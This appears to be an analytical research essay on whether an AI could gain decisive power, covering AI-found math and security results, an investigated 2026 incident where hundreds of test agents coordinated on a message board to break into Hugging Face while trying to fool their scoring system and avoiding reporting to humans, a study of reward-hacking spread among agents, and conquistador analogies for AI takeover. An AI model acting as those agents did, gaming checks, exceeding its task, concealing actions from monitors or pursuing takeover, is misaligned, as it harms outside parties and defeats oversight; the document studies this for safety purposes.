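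The two companies probably reached the decisive idea independently, but they shared nearly everything that led up to it. Both models could learn from the same decades of published research, and the October 6 release had just shown that AI could settle famous problems in this field, the kind of encouragement Bostrom saw in the Cold War races.

Outsiders caught up almost as quickly. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof, aiming for simplicity instead of the best possible speed, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed that the result also gave a faster way for an ordinary computer to imitate an idealised one that always guesses correctly. Meanwhile, OpenAI had arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third complexity theorist, Ryan Williams, to study its proof.

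### What computation achieved alone

Anthropic's paper reports that the model produced 14 million tokens in finding the core algorithm, the most encouraging number for anyone who thinks an AI could advance far without the wider economy. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of human work, that is at most 28 working days. The figure excludes the model's training, but it is still remarkably small for a question that had been open for 27 years.

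Other results took more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours with 10,000 AI agents. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. If all the agents worked throughout, the solution took about 100 years of agent time. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), in Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. The AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

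Mathematics suits this way of working unusually well. A proof is a text, so nobody has to manufacture it, and a computer can check it without waiting for a cell to grow or a machine part to arrive. The autumn's results are therefore strong evidence that thinking alone can produce major advances in knowledge, but much weaker evidence about molecular factories, because physical tests limit how fast those can be developed.

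The small number of tokens needed also makes a lasting lead less likely. If a discovery takes one developer a few million tokens, a rival with a comparable model has enough compute to attempt it too, and to make similar attempts on every other important problem in the field.

### Whether the pattern recurs

The October 6 release also contained a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*^3 operations for two *n*-by-*n* grids. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25. On November 24 the company added a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

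Here one company produced both halves of the answer. Outside researchers also proved the October result, but only after OpenAI had published it, so their work was imitation rather than a second discovery.

| First event | Later event | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model finds its 3-SAT algorithm (16 October) | OpenAI announces its refutation (26 October) | 10 |
| OpenAI announces its refutation (26 October) | Anthropic publishes its own | Less than 1 |
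| OpenAI announces its refutation (26 October) | Two outsiders have posted simpler proofs (by 28 October) | 2 at most |
| OpenAI publishes faster matrix multiplication (6 October) | OpenAI proves that no method is faster (24 November) | 49 |

The 3-SAT case does not show that rivals are always days apart. Two companies publishing the same theorem on the same day attracts attention, while a theorem that only one of them could prove looks like any other. OpenAI may have been months ahead on some of its 372 problems, or Anthropic may never have tried them.

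The matrix result illustrates one way a lead can end for good. Once 2.25 is known to be the limit, nobody can get ahead by finding a better exponent, and everyone who reads the paper has the best one. Faster multiplication would be valuable to an AI developer because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. But methods with record exponents have generally been too cumbersome for matrices of any practical size.

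### Why the refutation gave nobody power

The same difficulty makes the new 3-SAT algorithms useless in practice. Suppose that *K* is 1 in the formula, logarithms are to base 2, and a puzzle has as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe, so *n* is about 10^80. The new method would need about 2^(0.49*n*) steps. The old method would need 2^(0.386*n*), so it would be faster even on a puzzle this large.

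The real algorithms are slower still. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note posted the day after the announcement, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every combination on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Voss reports that, by Anthropic's own analysis, Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than that kind of search only above 10^10000 variables. No computer could store a puzzle of either size.

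The theoretical result is also narrow. It does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Fortnow noted that a comparable speed-up for every problem of this general type would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm. The refutation does not break modern encryption either. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this would take additional arguments that OpenAI has not made.

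So a system that had discovered this algorithm and kept it secret would have gained no power over anyone. A discovery's importance to science is a poor guide to its strategic value, and the more important of two discoveries can even be the less useful for gaining power.

### Discoveries that do affect security

The factoring records of September 2026 involved much less new science but had more practical effect. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on large numbers that are each the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds a number's two primes can read messages encrypted with that number. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long.

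PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes two new factoring records. On September 3, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's AI agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source programs to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. They did not discover a new method of factoring.

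Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the fastest known factoring method, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, is about 35 billion times as hard. The records therefore threaten people who still use old keys, who can protect themselves by switching to longer ones. Because the work started from open-source software, the first record-holder also had little to keep secret from the second.

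A more powerful secret would be a list of unknown flaws in common software. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that an automated system had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and had written patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An AI system that found these flaws and kept them secret could have used them against a great many computers, though it would have needed some access to each one.

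That danger might remain even if a second developer made the same discovery. When the discovery is a theorem, the first developer loses only the credit. A second developer that finds the same security flaw might report it, and the first would then lose its access as soon as people installed the patch, but it might also keep quiet and use the flaw itself.

### What companies may be holding back

The published results show how long the companies kept a few of their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI's October 6 release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem. The proof is dated September 23, so the company held it for about 13 days. Anthropic held its 3-SAT algorithm for ten days.

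Outsiders could not easily guess what was happening in between. On October 16, a Claude model inside Anthropic found the 3-SAT algorithm. Five days later, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow suggested that Claude might not be as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model. His comparison was reasonable for the Claude he could use, which was a different model.

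These delays cover only results that the companies eventually published. They had good reason to publish because a famous theorem brings prestige and reveals nothing that a competitor can sell. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. But a company that discovered a better way to train AI would have strong reasons to hide it, and outsiders might see only that its products were improving or becoming cheaper faster than expected.

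If OpenAI had kept its refutation secret, Anthropic would still have had one. Ideas that a good model can reach by reasoning from public knowledge are probably hard to monopolise for long, but a discovery that depends on private data or very large experiments might stay secret for years.

Estimates of the current gaps rely mostly on released models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). The evaluator METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). If models that anyone can download are still about four months behind, as in the May estimate, the best of them can complete tasks that would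 take a skilled person about 12 hours, compared with 27 hours for the leading models.

Such comparisons leave out unreleased models, which in October included the OpenAI model that had solved 372 open problems. A company that keeps its best model for its own research can look level with its competitors while pulling ahead. It can also believe it is far ahead when a rival has an equally good unreleased model.

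## The Hugging Face break-in: how well copies of an AI act together

As Ngo pointed out, an AI far ahead of its rivals would probably act through many copies of itself. A takeover would require those copies to pursue one plan, and an incident in July 2026 provides the best evidence so far on whether they would.

Copies of an AI seem to have several advantages over a human organisation. People who want to seize power have to recruit, and may have to bargain with allies, as the Spanish did in Mexico. An AI with enough computing power can start another copy instead. The copies share the same training, so they probably have similar aims and understand one another easily. One copy can also pass its notes to a thousand others in seconds.

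Human conspirators also have to worry about infiltrators and about a smaller group of insiders overthrowing them, as Bostrom wrote in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of his book. The risk grows with the size of the group. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that none would is less than one in a thousand.

Copies might escape this problem because their choices aren't independent. If one copy would keep quiet in a given situation, the others probably would too. But if the model is inclined to report the plan, hundreds of copies would probably report it. Copies also rarely face the same situation, because they have different instructions and have read different things.

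The idea that copies share a goal is also ambiguous. If they all want the same outcome in the world, they have no reason to compete. But if each copy wants a high score on its own task, they will cooperate when it helps them all and may stop when it doesn't. Which kind of goal they have depends on the model's training, so being copies doesn't guarantee that they want the same outcome.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

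In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with a task and some software tools, and meant each one to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 records of their reasoning and actions. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

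Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On the evening of July 8, an agent with one of these tasks found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software system, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. They took control of some of its servers and copied private code and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of them were copies of one another.

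Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task. But they believed the scoring system would read the records of their work and reject any answer not obtained in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. In an automated review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were interested in such clues, and this was the main motive for about 60. In its own report, OpenAI puts more weight on stealing solutions as a motive, which interested 89 of the 100.

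OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to defeat the nonexistent check, because they had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a research paper about the test. A group of copies may be especially prone to such errors, since its members are likely to misread evidence in the same way.

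### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to parts of it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

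Being copies seems to have helped the agents work together. They often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were running the same model on similar tasks. They also shared discoveries freely, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running certain experiments on the scoring system. Because of this risk, recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and could "save hundreds", and it apparently gave in. Like many volunteers, it believed it had already spoiled its own chance of a good score. However, the agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its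 work, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The agents also got in one another's way. They developed rules that let an agent veto a plan or ask others to wait, but some agents ignored these rules. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. On July 13, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, though one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. By the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring system.

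Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Those two agents were exceptions; a more typical agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

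### Whether copies inform on one another

None of the agents told a human. An automated search of the records found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

This is the investigation's most striking evidence that copies can keep a secret, but it doesn't rule out substantial disloyalty. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1-in-400 chance of reporting the others, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. At that rate, Alder, the hypothetical system with 5,000 copies, would have about a dozen informers. Alder's copies might also be more likely to report a plan to disarm every army than the agents were to report cheating on a test.

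An AI system assigned to monitor others may behave differently from one that merely sees them misbehave. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a second AI model that checks an agent's actions, on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI uses this reviewer in its products but had not used it in the test.

The investigation gives a reason to be cautious about such reviewers. Wijk and colleagues had six days and more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they warned that its summaries might be too charitable and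 make the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

### How people found out

The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI connected it with the company's agents. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

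On July 19, a security alert about other agents' activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May 12, and one of OpenAI's teams saw such messages around May 26. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then replaced the overloaded system, erasing the messages, and resumed testing on July 7. Agents were communicating again the next day.

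About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. That is more than half the time Alder needs to build its fleet. The agents aimed nearly all their concealment at automated checks and made little effort to hide from people. A group that tried harder to do so might go undetected for longer, although OpenAI has since increased its monitoring.

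The agents also depended on the company they were deceiving, because their models ran on its computers. By July 23 it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in lasting networks that would be hard to contain. Such a network would remove the easiest way to stop the agents, but its members would still have to agree on what to do.

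### How far an example can spread

Nobody told the agents to build a message board, but their training had encouraged cooperation. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some agents also learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and the training rewarded this. After OpenAI erased the old messages, agents independently set up two new boards within about five hours of each other. They had no old messages to copy, so the habit probably came from training.

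Once a board exists, however, agents can learn from what others post. Vaid tested how strongly such posts affect behaviour in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The study ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and Vaid recorded the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code, one of which required a wrong answer. Writing code to pass this faulty test counted as cheating, and the instructions forbade it. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

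When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' earlier code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap could arise because some problems were easier to cheat on than others. Vaid planted cheats in the record to isolate the effect of the example. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in another. The first model's starting rate was well above 7%, probably because these agents knew that the system accepted any code that passed.

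Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the other problem, no agents followed the planted cheat.

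Several other results suggest that the agents were copying a method that worked, rather than adopting a common aim. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Warnings from honest agents could also stop most of the cheating. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat.

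The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a mixed group, agents that behave this way might warn the others. In a group made entirely of copies, either all of the agents might behave this way or none might.

### What a common plan would look like

Agents can act together because they imitate one another, because the same thing would benefit each of them, or because they are all working towards some distant result. Imitation explains most of what Vaid found. In July, shared interest also mattered, because hundreds of agents had impossible tasks and a way to fool the scoring system would have helped them all. OpenAI found that tasks no model had ever solved made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents helped others even when it put them at a disadvantage,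 which suggests a general willingness to cooperate, but they were still working towards the same narrow aim.

Agents running one model also used the work of agents running another, with no sign of a common plan. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. To do this, they only had to find the material and recognize that it was useful.

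A takeover would require more cooperation. Alder's copies would have to work together for three months, compared with about five days for the agents on the board, and many of them would have to do jobs that brought them no reward of their own. They would also have to stay united after winning, when they could disagree about how to use their power.

Copies might show evidence of a common plan if they had unrelated tasks and could not communicate, yet all took steps towards the same distant result, such as secretly moving the model to outside computers. Neither imitation nor the pursuit of a better score would explain that. The evidence would be stronger if new copies resumed the project after their developer had erased every trace of it. Researchers could also assign some copies to monitor the rest. If the monitors reported ordinary cheating but concealed actions that served the project, they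 would be acting like conspirators. Neither the July records nor Vaid's experiments contain any such result.

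## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Alder's plan needs copies that stay united for months and a weapon that can defeat every army at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already argued that one project could win even a slow takeoff, thought a takeover might succeed with much less. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he pointed to three commanders of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually had at most about a thousand European soldiers, and their opponents were far richer and more numerous.

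Kokotajlo proposed that conquest is largely a matter of diplomacy. The conqueror gets people to obey by beating rivals one at a time, gaining allies for the next fight with each victory, and by seeming a better bet than anyone else who claims the throne. He was arguing against a simple picture of takeover, which he described in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that picture, a new AI starts in a laboratory with few resources, so it needs godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

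A force that grows in this way can start very small. Suppose an army of 500 soldiers triples with each campaign, as defeated or discontented groups join it. After five campaigns it has 121,500 fighters. If it instead loses a fifth of its fighters in each campaign, only about 160 are left. A modest advantage in weapons or skill could decide which of these happens, much as a tiny change in *k* decided whether the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor kept going or died away.

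### How the two empires fell

Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire, an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, ruled several million people. In September his men fought Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades, and Tlaxcala then became his most important ally. The Tlaxcalans contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of local ways of fighting, food, and a safe base, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021).

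In Tenochtitlan, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for several months. Cortés had no permission to conquer, and in 1520 the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left in the city massacred nobles at a festival, and the inhabitants revolted. In late June the Spaniards fled the city at night with heavy losses.

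The Spaniards returned the following year with an enormous native army and besieged the city from May to August 1521. Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers, according to the historian Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). After the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June, tens of thousands of the allies went home. They came back in July as the defenders retreated into one district, and the city surrendered on August 13.

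Pizarro had even fewer men. In November 1532 he reached the Inca town of Cajamarca with 168 soldiers, 62 of them on horseback. The emperor Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother and had a large army camped nearby. He came to meet the Spaniards with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them, killed 2,000 or more and took Atahualpa prisoner without losing a soldier. They executed him in July 1533 and captured the capital, Cusco, that November with the help of native allies.

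In 1536 Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, rebelled. He had gathered a huge army without the Spaniards noticing, and he trapped 196 of them in Cusco with about 500 native allies (HistoryNet). The Spanish cavalry proved almost invincible, and the city held out until reinforcements arrived from across the Americas (Cartwright, 2022, *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7*). But Manco defeated a force of 100 Spaniards and some 30,000 native auxiliaries that attacked his headquarters at Ollantaytambo.

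| Event | Spaniards | Native allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Ambush at Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | Few or none | 3,000–8,000 attendants, with an army outside the town |
| Start of the siege of Cusco, 1536 | 196 | About 500 | Tens of thousands at least |
| Battle of Ollantaytambo, 1537 | 100 | About 30,000 | 20,000 or more |

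The large numbers are rough, and many of the people who recorded these wars wanted something from the Spanish king. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, 2015) explains that Cortés wrote his reports partly to excuse his disobedience. Native towns described their own services when they petitioned for lower taxes and other privileges. Both Cortés and the towns had reason to exaggerate their part in the victory.

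Spain did not firmly control either empire when its capital fell. Restall writes that when Tenochtitlan surrendered, the states poised to dominate the region were Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, both native. Spaniards kept fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years, still with more native soldiers than Spanish ones. In Peru, the last Inca resistance ended in 1572, 40 years after Cajamarca.

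Kokotajlo doesn't think this delay matters much. In a later discussion, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he argued that people have lost once they no longer have a realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. That test is sensible for an AI takeover too, but it implies that the conquest of Peru took longer than the capture of Atahualpa suggests, because Manco still had a realistic chance of driving the Spanish out four years later.

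### Which advantages mattered

After publishing his essay, Kokotajlo recorded his predictions and then read a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests. One reader objected that the book was too old, because historians have since found many more documents and become more careful about the conquerors' own claims. Kokotajlo's results are still useful because they separate factors that his essay had mostly treated together.

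He ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, ahead of steel armour, steel weapons and guns. The Aztecs learned to fight cavalry only by losing battles to it, and never fully mastered the long pikes that might have stopped it. In Mexico, the small fleet the Spaniards built to control the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been essential. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Even with these technologies, the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times.

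Kokotajlo suggested that an AI might gain a comparable advantage from software alone, such as better programs for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers or persuading people. However, the Aztecs could not breed horses or start making steel in two years, whereas a modern army might copy or block a new program in weeks. The Spaniards also relied on weapons that others had developed. They brought them from Europe, where farms, mines and workshops had produced them for ordinary buyers. The conquests are therefore no evidence for or against the production assumption, that an AI could build new technology without the wider economy.

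Technology only partly explains the conquests. Kokotajlo asked his readers to imagine that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than the Spaniards did, and he thought this was because they lacked experience. Spaniards had been conquering islands and coasts for decades, and Pizarro spoke to Cortés before setting out. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro pass their forts, came unarmed to meet him, and went on obeying Atahualpa after his capture.

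The gap was smaller in Mexico, where Kokotajlo was surprised by how well the Aztecs kept track of Cortés from the moment he arrived. It might even be reversed for AI, since no AI system has ever taken over a country, while people have been writing about the possibility for decades. Kokotajlo supposed that greater intelligence might make up for the lack of experience, but the conquests don't support this idea, because he did not think the Spaniards were much cleverer than their opponents.

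Capturing the ruler kept a tiny Spanish force alive for months in Peru, because Atahualpa's subjects feared for his life and followed his orders, but in Mexico it ended in an uprising within a year. Modern states have rules of succession partly to limit the damage from losing a leader, so an AI that controlled or impersonated one president might not control the country for long.

The most disputed factor is disease. Smallpox seems to have reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés. Kokotajlo pointed out that it struck after the Spaniards had fled Tenochtitlan, and that it killed their allies as well as their enemies. He concluded that without smallpox, Cortés would still have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. When readers pressed him on this, he limited his claim about small forces to "times of chaos & disruption". He removed that limit after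 reading three long histories.

Peru gives a stronger reason to keep that limit. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and Atahualpa and his half-brother then fought a war over the throne. The loss of population alone might not have been decisive. If nine people in ten die, an invader who faced odds of 10,000 to one still faces odds of 1,000 to one. But the epidemic also led to the civil war, and the losing side had good reason to welcome Atahualpa's capture. An AI could wait for a similar crisis, since wars are common, but it would lose its lead by waiting.

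Afonso's campaigns help separate these causes because neither plague nor civil war played a part in them. Between 1506 and 1513 he took strategic ports from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. That supports Kokotajlo's view that small forces can win without an epidemic. But Afonso had better ships and more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro, and he was not trying to rule whole empires. One of Kokotajlo's critics also said that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and less in China. European expansion went furthest where the opposition was most vulnerable, but an AI seeking to control the world would also have to defeat the strongest states.

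### Who did the fighting

Kokotajlo traces his idea to a comment in Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*. The commenter gave the Spanish in America as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, saying that a few hundred men had twice conquered a large empire. Another participant replied that the attackers numbered far more than a few hundred because many local rebels had joined them.

Historians of Mexico largely agree with that reply. Brian and colleagues write that so few Europeans could hardly have subdued the region if its peoples had united against them. Even Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that ruled the empire, was divided. Its ruler fled to Tenochtitlan as the Spaniards approached, while several of his brothers and half-brothers fought for the Spaniards.

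Archaeologists also found physical evidence in two Inca cemeteries near Lima, the city Manco's forces attacked in 1536. Bower's *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* reports that the skeletons gave the first direct evidence of Incas killed by Spaniards. But according to NOVA's *The Producer's Story*, only three of 70 people in one cemetery had clearly died from Spanish weapons. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?*, quotes the archaeologists' finding that native weapons, such as clubs, probably caused most of the skull injuries from around the time of death. These injuries do not prove who struck the blows, because Spaniards may have borrowed the clubs, as Current World Archaeology's *Incas under fire* mentions. Some of the dead may also have died in earlier conflicts, since the burials go back to about 1470.

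Kokotajlo agreed that the Spaniards had a lot of local help, but replied that an AGI would too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them or secretly manipulating events, and somehow ending up in charge. In his essay, he imagined AGI advisers using the humans who obeyed them to put down rebellions by those who didn't.

For this to work, the allies have to misjudge what will happen after they win. Carballo explains that the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed, because a victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala still benefited from the alliance. It kept a degree of self-government for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.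 A government that accepted an AI's help against a dangerous enemy might likewise gain a good deal before finding that it could no longer refuse the AI's advice.

The reply keeps open the possibility of a takeover by a small force, but it weakens the claim that an AI could do it largely apart from society. Suppose Alder gives up its secret factory and becomes the chief military adviser to a government at war. It designs better drones, and the government's factories build them. Alder no longer needs a machine that can disarm every army in a day, or an eight-month lead in which to build it. But the soldiers, factories and money belong to other people, and the plan fails if they stop cooperating. If an AI contributed as small a share of the fighting force as the Spaniards did at Tenochtitlan, existing society would supply more than 99% of that force.

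Such a takeover could still count as economy-independent if Alder's inventions were the main source of its power and its allies merely helped to deploy them. The conquest of Mexico doesn't fit that description well, because Tlaxcala had not been able to overthrow the empire by itself and the Spaniards could not have done it without Tlaxcala. An AI that relied on allies would also be easier to detect than one that relied on a hidden factory. People could look for an AI that was gaining authority over armies or offering secret help to rival governments, and a faction that learned of its plans could turn against it.

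Competition might push an AI towards this route. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024) argues that Cortés attacked before he could be confident of winning because he feared that another European would conquer the Aztecs first. AI systems with close rivals might also strike early and seek human allies to improve their chances. A short lead, which would ruin Alder's original plan, could therefore make an alliance more attractive. A lead that short would also give people a better chance of winning. According to the essay, the Aztecs could have won if events had gone slightly differently.

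### Counting the failures

Famous conquests are a biased sample of attempted ones. Kokotajlo denied picking his cases to suit his argument. He said he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a similar story, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. He thought three such victories from one small region were unlikely to be luck, and noted that the Americas had no other empires the size of the Aztec and Inca empires that Spaniards could have failed to conquer.

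A third success shows that the first two were not unique, but searching for successes can't show how many attempts failed. When someone at his talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not know the figure for the rest of the world. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

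A fair count would start from attempts, so researchers would have to choose a period and decide in advance what qualifies as one, for instance every expedition of fewer than 2,000 outsiders that tried to subdue a state with at least 100 times as many people. They would need to search for expeditions that starved or turned back, which left fewer records. They would also need a date for judging success, because Cortés had captured the Aztec capital by 1521 but was far from governing Mexico. They could not treat the cases as independent, because Pizarro learned from Cortés, and Brian and colleagues describe how the Spaniards used each conquered territory as a base for the next expedition.

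If three out of four attempts at conquest succeeded, small forces with modest advantages would be formidable, but if it was three out of 60, the success rate would be only 5%. Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests are occasionally possible, which is compatible with a low rate. A 5% rate could still be alarming if many AI systems tried, since 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because a failed AI takeover would put every government on its guard, whereas news of the conquest of Mexico never reached the Incas.

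## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States alone had the atomic bomb, yet it did not end up controlling the world. It tested one on July 16, 1945, dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, and kept its monopoly until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on August 29, 1949. No other case comes as close to one actor holding a breakthrough weapon that nobody could match. The Spaniards, for instance, had better weapons than the people they conquered, but other Europeans had the same weapons.

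### A national industry

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, drew on the wider economy. It had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the money went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs. An AI that replaced all of those physicists would still have needed the plants to produce the material for a bomb.

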